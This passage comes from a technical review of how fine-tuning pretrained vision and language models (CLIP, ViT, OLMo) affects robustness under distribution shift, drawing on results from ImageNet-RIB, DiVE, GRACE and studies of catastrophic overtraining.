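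Nearly all of this evidence concerns CLIP on ImageNet or DomainNet. On the two WILDS tasks, where the zero-shot model does badly, the gains are smaller or uncertain. SAE-FT raised worst-region accuracy on FMoW's satellite images from 40.2% to 42.8%, the same gain as the plain penalty on features. On iWildCam's animal photographs, it raised the score under distribution shift from 35.6 to 38.1, with a standard deviation of 1.6, while the plain penalty lowered it to 34.7 and an equal mixture of weights lowered it to 30.8. A constraint that keeps a model close to a poor starting point can interfere with learning the task.

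### Optimiser and learning rate

The optimiser also constrains fine-tuning, because it determines how far each layer moves. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) changes each weight by the learning rate times its gradient, so a layer whose gradients are ten times larger than the others' moves ten times as far. Adam and its variant AdamW divide each weight's step by the recent size of its gradient, which makes the steps more even across layers.

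*How to Fine-Tune Vision Models with SGD* (2022) compared SGD and AdamW for seven models on five distribution-shift benchmarks. AdamW did better, often by a wide margin, on vision transformers and ConvNeXt, a newer kind of convolutional network. The differences were smaller on the older ResNets. The gap was larger for models with unusually large gradients in the first layer, the embedding layer, which turns image patches into vectors. The paper presents this only as a correlation. Its remedy is to freeze the embedding layer, which holds only 0.7% of the weights in a base-sized vision transformer, and train everything else with SGD.

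A higher learning rate raises in-distribution accuracy but lowers accuracy under shift, as in Wortsman and colleagues' runs, and Nam and colleagues found that longer training does the same. A new method can therefore look good because its baseline was trained for too long or at too high a learning rate. Suzuki and colleagues reduced this risk by choosing each method's learning rate on validation data. On the WILDS tasks, though, this gave DiVE a learning rate three times as high as the other methods', so its advantage there reflects the combination of its penalty and learning rate.

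### Sketches of lemons and types of aircraft

Papers on robust fine-tuning often report accuracy both on the same task under shift, such as recognising a sketch of a lemon after training on photographs of lemons, and on different tasks, such as telling types of aircraft apart. For a different task, researchers usually combine the fine-tuned image encoder with new captions, so the score depends on the match between images and text, which ordinary fine-tuning does nothing to preserve.

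A method can preserve one ability and lose the other. In the experiments of Suzuki and colleagues, FLYP scored 0.8 points above the zero-shot model on ImageNet's shifted sets but 16.5 points below it on ten other tasks:

| Method | ImageNet | Average of five shifted sets | Average of ten other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 68.3 | 58.7 | 66.0 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 81.3 | 54.9 | 35.7 |
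| FLYP | 82.2 | 59.5 | 49.5 |
| FLYP, then weight averaging | 82.5 | 62.3 | 57.3 |
| DiVE | 82.5 | 63.2 | 63.7 |
| DiVE, then weight averaging | 82.6 | 63.5 | 64.6 |

DiVE's advantage is much clearer on the other tasks, where it led FLYP by 7.3 points even after averaging. But it needed almost three times as much memory as FLYP and 64% more time per epoch. SAE-FT added only about 5% to the computing time of ordinary fine-tuning and scored 87.8% on four other datasets, compared with 86.7% for the zero-shot model. But those four datasets are an easier test because they contain everyday objects much like ImageNet's.

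The loss on other tasks varies even more between papers than the loss under shift. After ordinary fine-tuning on ImageNet, accuracy on a dataset of car models fell from 64.7% to 10.8% in Suzuki and colleagues' experiments, but only from 51.5% to 45.4% in *The Geometry of Robustness*. The second paper used the smaller ViT-B/32, and its fine-tuned model scored 74.9% on ImageNet, while Nam and colleagues reached 79.2% with the same architecture. Lighter training may explain much of why its car accuracy fell less.

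### Adding resistance to attacks

*The Geometry of Robustness* (2026) sets itself a harder goal. The aim is a model that is accurate on ImageNet, robust to natural shifts and resistant to adversarial images. Its method, GRACE, trains only LoRA matrices and minimises

cross-entropy + λ₁ · L_weights + λ₂ · L_features.

L_weights is the loss after small changes to both the pixels and the weights, chosen to raise the loss as much as possible. Lowering it favours solutions that tolerate such changes. L_features compares three versions of an image's feature vector: the original, one from the attacked image and one from the altered weights. It is the volume of the three-dimensional box that the vectors span. This volume shrinks to almost zero when all three vectors coincide, but it also vanishes when only two do, so this term alone does not guarantee that the attacked image keeps its original features.

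The results for CLIP's ViT-B/32 show the three-way trade-off. The shifted average covers ImageNetV2, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch. In the column for attacked images, the attacker could change each colour value by at most 4 steps out of 255.

| Method | ImageNet | Attacked ImageNet | Average of three shifted sets | ImageNet-A | Average of eight other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 63.4 | 0.0 | 55.6 | 32.7 | 59.3 |
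| Ordinary fine-tuning | 74.9 | 0.0 | 56.0 | 22.5 | 57.2 |
| TPGM | 74.1 | 0.0 | 56.9 | 32.4 | 58.2 |
| PMG-AFT | 58.2 | 26.8 | 41.6 | 8.2 | 45.2 |
| GRACE | 74.2 | 25.4 | 54.4 | 20.0 | 59.6 |

GRACE resists attacks almost as well as PMG-AFT, which also trains on adversarial images, and scores 16 points higher on ordinary ImageNet pictures. The paper reports GRACE's robustness to shift as 57.0%, close to the zero-shot model's 57.4%, but these figures average the shifted sets with the eight other tasks. On the shifted sets alone, GRACE scored 1.2 points below the zero-shot model and 1.6 below ordinary fine-tuning. It also lost 12.7 points on ImageNet-A, where TPGM lost almost nothing. For a developer who expects unusual photographs but no attackers, TPGM would be a better choice than GRACE.

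## Which models and datasets lose the most, and when does fine-tuning do no harm?

Fine-tuning can leave a model's accuracy under distribution shift almost unchanged or eliminate most of it. In tests by Hwang and colleagues, a ViT-B/16 pretrained on ImageNet gained 1.3 points on average, while the same architecture pretrained on LAION-2B, a collection of two billion captioned web images, lost 38.1 points. The LAION-2B model was much more accurate than the ImageNet model before fine-tuning but much less accurate afterwards.

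### Fine-tuning on one ImageNet variant and testing on the others

These results come from ImageNet-RIB (Robustness Inheritance Benchmark), described in the 2026 version of *Large Pretraining Datasets Don't Guarantee Robustness after Fine-Tuning in Image Classification*. Most experiments fine-tune a model on ImageNet and test it on the variants. ImageNet-RIB fine-tunes on the variants themselves. It uses the five shifted sets described earlier and three that a computer made by altering ImageNet's 50,000 held-out photographs. ImageNet-Cartoon and ImageNet-Drawing change their style, and ImageNet-C adds noise, blur and similar damage. The procedure has three steps:

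1. Fine-tune the model on one variant, i.
2. Average the change in accuracy on the other seven: RI_i = (1/7) Σ_{j≠i} [A_i(j) − A_pre(j)], where A_pre(j) and A_i(j) are the accuracies on variant j before and after fine-tuning.
3. Repeat this for all eight variants and average the results.

In the main comparison, every model had already trained on ImageNet after pretraining, so it started with a trained classification head for all 1,000 classes. Fine-tuning lasted 10 epochs and used SGD with a learning rate of 0.001. The table shows average accuracies for ViT-B/16. AugReg is a training recipe that combines data augmentation and regularisation.

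| Pretraining data | Images | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1K, with AugReg | 1.3 million | 42.7 | 44.0 | +1.3 |
| ImageNet-21K | 14 million | 50.1 | 50.0 | −0.1 |
| ImageNet-21K, with AugReg | 14 million | 57.8 | 52.3 | −5.5 |
| OpenAI's captioned images | 400 million | 60.6 | 22.6 | −38.0 |
| LAION-2B | 2 billion | 61.5 | 23.4 | −38.1 |

The LAION-2B model's higher starting accuracy explains little of the difference, since the ImageNet-21K model with AugReg started less than 4 points lower and lost only 5.5 points. Chance doesn't explain it either, since three runs with different random seeds gave almost identical averages.

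The LAION-2B model also lost an average of 28.5 points on ImageNet itself. It had therefore become worse at recognising ImageNet's classes in general, which also lowered its accuracy on sketches and odd photographs.

The ImageNet-1K model gained little overall, but the effect varied with the fine-tuning set. Fine-tuning on ImageNet-C raised accuracy on the other sets by 5.9 points, while fine-tuning on ImageNet-A lowered it by 4.0. Some of the gains are probably inflated, because ImageNet-C, ImageNet-Cartoon and ImageNet-Drawing are altered versions of the same photographs. A model fine-tuned on one has already seen the photographs behind the other two. ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch also share some images.

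### The methods that lose least also learn least

Hwang and colleagues compared ordinary fine-tuning with several remedies, including two from research on continual learning, which tries to teach networks new tasks without erasing old ones. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) adds the penalty

R = ½ Σ_k F_k (θ_k − θ₀,k)²,

where θ₀,k is the pretrained value of weight k and F_k estimates how important that weight is. With every F_k equal to 1, this is L2-SP. Learning without forgetting (LwF) is a form of distillation that trains the model to keep reproducing its old outputs on the new images. The "soup" in the table averages the weights of the pretrained model and three fine-tuned ones (ordinary, EWC and LwF).

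| Method | ImageNet-1K, AugReg | ImageNet-21K, AugReg | OpenAI | LAION-2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | +1.3 | −5.5 | −38.0 | −38.1 |
| LP-FT | +2.3 | −2.6 | −36.9 | −37.1 |
| LwF | +3.1 | −1.0 | −33.1 | −33.9 |
| WiSE-FT, α = 0.5 | +3.6 | +1.7 | −18.1 | −21.6 |
| Soup | +3.9 | +2.2 | −16.0 | −17.9 |
| EWC | +2.8 | +0.6 | −12.7 | −12.5 |
| LoRA | +0.9 | −2.1 | −3.6 | −3.6 |
| Linear probing | +0.7 | −0.3 | −2.0 | −2.0 |

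LP-FT, which trains the head before the whole network, reduced the LAION-2B model's drop by only one point. The model already had a well-trained ImageNet head, so the small benefit is unsurprising, and a badly aligned starting head is unlikely to have caused this collapse.

Linear probing and LoRA preserved the most accuracy, but they also learned little from the new images. On the ImageNet-A pictures used for training, the ImageNet-1K model scored 15.0% before fine-tuning and 97.5% after full fine-tuning. It reached 54.3% with EWC, 42.4% with linear probing and 18.7% with LoRA. Linear probing doesn't always preserve more accuracy than full fine-tuning. For a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, it lowered accuracy on the other sets by 11.2 points, compared with 5.2 for full fine-tuning.

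Averaging the pretrained and fine-tuned weights equally left the LAION-2B model 21.6 points worse, although the same method had improved zero-shot CLIP in Wortsman and colleagues' experiments. Giving the pretrained weights 90% of the mixture cut the loss to 2.4 points. Hwang and colleagues used the test results to find that proportion, so a developer without those results could not count on finding it.

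### Does more pretraining data make a model more fragile?

In the first table, models pretrained on more data tend to be more fragile, but they also differ in other ways. The largest jump in robustness loss is between models that learned from labels and models that learned from captions. AugReg also raised the loss from 0.1 to 5.5 points for models pretrained on the same ImageNet-21K images.

A better test compares CLIP models with each other. Hwang and colleagues fine-tuned four versions of CLIP's ViT-B/32 from their zero-shot heads, without training on ImageNet first. They also fine-tuned the same models on photographs of 196 types of car and tested them on the ImageNet variants. The table gives average accuracy on the variants.

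| Pretraining data | Zero-shot | After fine-tuning on ImageNet variants | After fine-tuning on cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-100M | 38.6 | 31.3 | 28.6 |
| LAION-400M | 42.6 | 18.8 | 9.2 |
| OpenAI, 400 million | 41.4 | 14.4 | 3.9 |
| LAION-2B | 48.7 | 15.7 | 4.8 |

The LAION-100M model started with the lowest accuracy and finished with the highest in both experiments, so the models pretrained on more images did not lose more accuracy just because they started higher. Most of the difference is between 100 million and 400 million images. On the larger ViT-B/16, average accuracy after fine-tuning was 19.0% for LAION-400M and 16.1% for LAION-2B.

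This is the best evidence for the claim, but the models came from a public library and were not trained under identical conditions, so they may differ in more than the number of images. Architecture also matters. A ConvNeXt, which is a convolutional network, lost 16.9 points when pretrained on LAION-2B, less than half the loss of the ViT-B/16 pretrained on the same data.

The results for small ResNet-50 CLIP models are less convincing. Models pretrained on 12 million and 15 million captioned images lost only 7.1 and 2.6 points, while OpenAI's lost 24.1. But the first two started at average accuracies of just 21.4% and 15.3%, and all three finished between 12% and 15%.

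### A gentler optimiser removes most of the loss

Hwang and colleagues fine-tuned all these models with the same settings, which may suit some better than others. They chose SGD with a learning rate of 0.001 because it is standard for ImageNet classifiers, but papers on fine-tuning CLIP usually use AdamW with a rate near 0.00001. When Hwang and colleagues switched to that setting, the LAION-2B model's average loss shrank from 38.1 points to 4.8.

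| Pretraining data | Change, SGD at 0.001 | Change, AdamW at 0.00001 | Average accuracy after AdamW |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1K, AugReg | +1.3 | +1.7 | 44.4 |
| OpenAI | −38.0 | −5.7 | 54.9 |
| LAION-2B | −38.1 | −4.8 | 56.7 |

The models pretrained on captions still lost the most, but the ranking by final accuracy reversed. With the gentler setting, the LAION-2B model was 12 points more accurate after fine-tuning than the ImageNet-1K model. A developer who can choose the optimiser therefore has little reason to prefer the weaker model.

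The gently trained LAION-2B model still fitted 99.7% of its fine-tuning images, so learning less does not explain the result. Models pretrained on labelled images can also collapse. With AdamW at a learning rate of 0.001, the ImageNet-1K model lost 30.5 points and the LAION-2B model lost 56.1.

Lowering the learning rate while keeping SGD did not work as well. The LAION-2B model forgot more slowly, but by the time it had fitted the fine-tuning data, it had still lost much more than the 5.5 points lost by the ImageNet-21K model. This may be because a lower rate shrinks SGD's steps without making them more even across layers. Weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero rather than towards their pretrained values, increased the loss, which reached 59.3 points at the strongest setting.

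### Small fine-tuning sets

The collapse does not require long training. Some of the variants are far smaller than ImageNet, and ten epochs on ImageNet-A in batches of 64 take about 1,200 updates, compared with about 25,000 in Wortsman and colleagues' runs on ImageNet.

Hwang and colleagues fine-tuned a LAION-2B CLIP model on subsets of ImageNet's training images to isolate the effect of dataset size. With few images per class, accuracy fell sharply on both ImageNet and the shifted sets, but it recovered as the subsets grew. The pattern persisted when they changed the learning rate or the number of epochs.

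Fine-tuning on small datasets did less harm to models pretrained on labelled images. With fewer than 10 images per class, the ImageNet-21K model lost much less accuracy on the fine-tuning task than the LAION-2B models did, and the ImageNet-1K model improved.

Early overfitting did not seem to cause the large models' losses. They learned the fine-tuning images more slowly than the ImageNet-21K model, yet their accuracy on the other sets dropped near the start of fine-tuning. Holding out a fifth of the fine-tuning images to choose when to stop slightly increased the LAION-2B model's loss, to 40.4 points.

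### How missing classes lower the score

ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R and ObjectNet also lack most of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. If a model fine-tuned on the 200 classes of ImageNet-A stops predicting the other 800, it can score at most 20% on ImageNet-Sketch, which has 50 sketches of each class. The LAION-2B model would fall from 55.4% to 20% or less even if it still recognised sketches as well as before.

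Mai, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning is Fine, if Calibrated*, studied this problem directly. They fine-tuned classifiers on about half the classes of a dataset and tested them on all of them. For ResNet-50 models pretrained on ImageNet, they averaged the results on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch:

| Version | Classes in the fine-tuning data | Missing classes |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 23.5 | 23.8 |
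| Fine-tuned | 81.3 | 3.5 |
| Fine-tuned, with the best correction | 73.6 | 47.6 |

When its predictions were restricted to the missing classes, the fine-tuned model was at least as accurate as before fine-tuning, so it had not forgotten them. Its features had also improved. Mai and colleagues assigned each picture to the class with the nearest average feature vector, a method that ignores the head, and found that fine-tuning raised accuracy on the missing classes from 32.5% to 50.5%.

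The damage was in the scores. No fine-tuning image belongs to a missing class, so the cross-entropy loss pushes the scores of all the missing classes down and never rewards a high one. The correction adds a constant γ to those scores before the model chooses:

prediction = the class c with the largest (score of c + γ · 1[c is missing]).

Suppose a picture shows a teapot. The model gives a score of 8 to "lemon", a class in the fine-tuning data, and scores of 6 and 4 to the missing classes "teapot" and "kettle", so it predicts "lemon". Adding γ = 3 to the score of every missing class raises "teapot" to 9, and the prediction becomes "teapot". Adding the same constant to every missing class doesn't change their order, so the correction works only if the model still ranks them correctly relative to each other.

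The 47.6% in the table is optimistic because Mai and colleagues chose γ using the test data. Two ways of estimating γ without examples of the missing classes gave 30.5% and 54.0%, though the second lowered accuracy on the fine-tuned classes to 60.1%. The same approach worked for CLIP on eight other datasets, where accuracy on the missing classes fell from 57.4% to 39.1% after fine-tuning and rose to 62.8% with the best γ.

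Training a linear network changes an image's features most when the image resembles the training images. Kumar and colleagues use this property to explain distortion, and Mai and colleagues use it to explain why the features improve. If training on sketches of dogs teaches the network to cope with sketches, a sketch of a cat may benefit too. In Mai and colleagues' tests, the missing classes came in the same style as the training images. The change could do harm if the network were instead given a photograph of a cat.

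Missing classes probably contribute to the losses in ImageNet-RIB. ImageNet-A and ObjectNet, which both lack most of ImageNet's classes, were the only two fine-tuning sets that lowered the ImageNet-1K model's average. But missing classes cannot be the whole cause, because the large models' accuracy also collapsed when Hwang and colleagues fine-tuned them on ImageNet's 50,000 held-out photographs, which cover all 1,000 classes. The table shows the change in accuracy for several models on the five shifted sets that do not reuse those photographs.

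| Pretraining data | ImageNetV2 | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | ObjectNet | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1K, AugReg | +0.4 | +8.3 | +2.9 | +1.5 | +4.2 | +3.5 |
| ImageNet-21K, AugReg | −3.4 | −1.0 | −2.7 | −3.8 | −0.5 | −2.3 |
| OpenAI | −15.8 | −33.4 | −31.0 | −31.2 | −20.2 | −26.3 |
| LAION-2B | −16.2 | −28.9 | −32.5 | −32.0 | −20.7 | −26.1 |

This test also rules out an unfamiliar style as the main cause. The models had already trained on over a million ImageNet photographs, yet fine-tuning on 50,000 more of the same kind lowered accuracy by 26 points.

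### The layer that changes most is not the cause

To find the damage inside the network, Hwang and colleagues used the similarity measure CKA to compare each layer's features before and after fine-tuning on ImageNet-R. Deeper layers changed more in all the models, and earlier layers also changed a lot in the OpenAI and LAION-2B models. The change stood out in the second fully connected layer of the sixth of the 12 transformer blocks, but the layer just before it showed no such change.

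Freezing that layer's weights raised the LAION-2B model's average loss from 38.1 points to 50.1, when it should have helped if changes to the layer caused the collapse. This doesn't rule out the layer as the cause, because its outputs still change when its inputs do, and the other layers may have changed more to compensate. But it does show that a repair should not necessarily start with the layer that changes most visibly.

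### Language models that train for longer

Research on language models supports the idea that more pretraining can make a network harder to fine-tune. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) compared copies of OLMo-1B, an open model with a billion parameters, saved at different points in one pretraining run. The copies share an architecture and a data source, so this comparison is cleaner than the one between CLIP models. They fine-tuned each copy to follow instructions and chose its learning rate by how well it followed them.

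The pretrained model kept improving with more pretraining, but the fine-tuned model did not. After fine-tuning on one set of conversations, the version pretrained on 3 trillion tokens was about 3% worse at following instructions and about 2% worse on ARC, a set of science questions, than the version pretrained on 2.3 trillion. Its overall performance fell to the level of a version pretrained on 1.5 trillion tokens. Springer and colleagues call this catastrophic overtraining, though the drop was only a few percent.

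OLMo-7B showed no such decline up to 3 trillion tokens. That is about 430 tokens per parameter, whereas the decline in OLMo-1B began at about 2,500. If the decline depends on this ratio, OLMo-7B would need roughly 17 trillion tokens to show it, but two models are too few to infer that reliably.

Springer and colleagues then pretrained their own small models, with 15 to 90 million parameters, on 4 to 128 billion tokens. They added random noise of a fixed size to the weights and measured how much worse the models became at predicting text. The damage grew steadily with the amount of pretraining, and the same happened when they fine-tuned the models at a fixed learning rate.

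They explain this with a two-layer linear network that learns its features one at a time, from the strongest to the weakest. Learning a feature of strength σ reduces the squared error by σ². But it also gives the noise something new to disturb. With d input dimensions and noise of variance γ² in each weight, the cost is 2dγ²σ, so the net change in error is

(2dγ² − σ) · σ.

If d = 100 and γ = 0.05, then 2dγ² = 0.5. Learning a feature of strength 0.8 lowers the noisy network's error by 0.24, while learning one of strength 0.3 raises it by 0.06. Later features are weaker, so more pretraining eventually makes the noisy network worse even as the original network keeps improving. This happens later in pretraining when the disturbance is smaller.

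A lower learning rate can compensate for this sensitivity, but only if the model can still learn the new task at that rate. Even when Springer and colleagues tuned the learning rate for each task, longer pretraining eventually made the small models worse at general text prediction after fine-tuning on four of the six tasks shown.

*(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (Rofin, Varre and Flammarion, 2026) suggests that the main cause may be lowering the learning rate towards the end of pretraining, rather than the number of tokens. The argument uses sharpness, which is how steeply the loss curves upwards around the current weights. For a loss of (s/2)w², a gradient step with learning rate η multiplies w by 1 − ηs, which is stable only if the sharpness s is below 2/η. A lower learning rate therefore lets training settle in sharper places, where a given change in the weights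 does more damage.

Some of the evidence comes from SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model whose learning rate stayed constant for most of pretraining and then fell. Sharpness and forgetting both stayed flat while the rate was constant and rose when it fell. Rofin and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence is correlational. The falling rate is also unlikely to be the only cause, because Springer and colleagues lowered the rate to zero in all their small models and still found that longer pretraining increased sensitivity.

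Other studies suggest that developers can avoid much of the problem. *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) argues for skipping the final reduction in the learning rate. *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) uses the pretrained model as is and makes the switch to fine-tuning less abrupt. With this change, OLMo-1B no longer got worse with longer pretraining, and the last checkpoint gave the best result on one instruction dataset. In *Reusing Overtrained Language Models Saturates Scaling* (2025), models pretrained for a very long time had larger gradients in a second stage of training, which fits the sensitivity account.

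The same explanation could apply to CLIP, which collapsed under SGD but did well with small AdamW steps. Adding equal amounts of noise to the weights of the LAION-100M, LAION-400M and LAION-2B models would test this explanation with little compute.

### When full fine-tuning does best under shift

In *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning*, Li and colleagues found little sign of a trade-off between accuracy and robustness to distribution shift. They fine-tuned a vision transformer on one of DomainNet's six styles and tested it on the others. Full fine-tuning reached 73% accuracy under shift and linear probing 61%, whereas Kumar and colleagues found linear probing ahead on DomainNet. The five other methods, including LoRA, came close to full fine-tuning. Accuracy under shift rose along with in-distribution accuracy, then levelled off and fell only slightly.

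Differences in the pretrained features may explain much of the disagreement. Kumar and colleagues used CLIP, which was pretrained on many drawings from the web, so linear probing could rely on features that already suited drawings. Li and colleagues used a model pretrained on ImageNet-21K, which consists mainly of photographs, so it had more to learn about drawings and less robustness to lose. It also had no zero-shot head, so the study compares fine-tuning methods with each other but cannot show whether any of them lost accuracy that the pretrained model had.

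The amount of fine-tuning data also differed. DomainNet has almost 590,000 images, or about 98,000 per style, while Kumar and colleagues trained on about 20,000 sketches. Li and colleagues also report each run's peak accuracy under shift. A developer without shifted test data could not tell when to stop training to get that accuracy, but the small decline after the peak suggests that this matters little here.

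Models trained on photographs averaged 64% under shift, and models trained on crude doodles averaged 72%. The two averages cover different test images, because each leaves out the style the models were trained on. Only the models trained on photographs had to classify both doodles and every other kind of drawing, so the gap doesn't show that doodles are better training data.

### Fine-tuning for robustness itself

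In all these experiments, the only fine-tuning objective was to give correct answers on the training images. Fine-tuning with a different objective can increase robustness. In *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned ten models that turn microscope images of tissue into features. These features often reveal which scanner or stain a laboratory used, which can mislead a classifier built on them, so the researchers fine-tuned the models to be less sensitive to these differences.

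The robustness index is high when images with similar features share a tissue or cancer type and low when they share a hospital. Fine-tuning raised the index for all ten models, from an average of 0.72 to 0.87. Before fine-tuning, one model's features for lymph-node images grouped by hospital, with no relation to whether the tissue contained cancer. Afterward, they grouped by whether it contained cancer, with almost no relation to the hospital. The fine-tuning used no images from the five hospitals in this test.

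The models' average score on 63 tasks, such as identifying tumour types and predicting survival, also rose from 54.9 to 56.6, and all ten models improved. They started with a known weakness that fine-tuning could correct, whereas CLIP starts out broadly robust, and training on ImageNet labels does nothing to preserve that robustness. However, the robustness index measures how features group together, not how accurate a classifier trained at one hospital would be at another.
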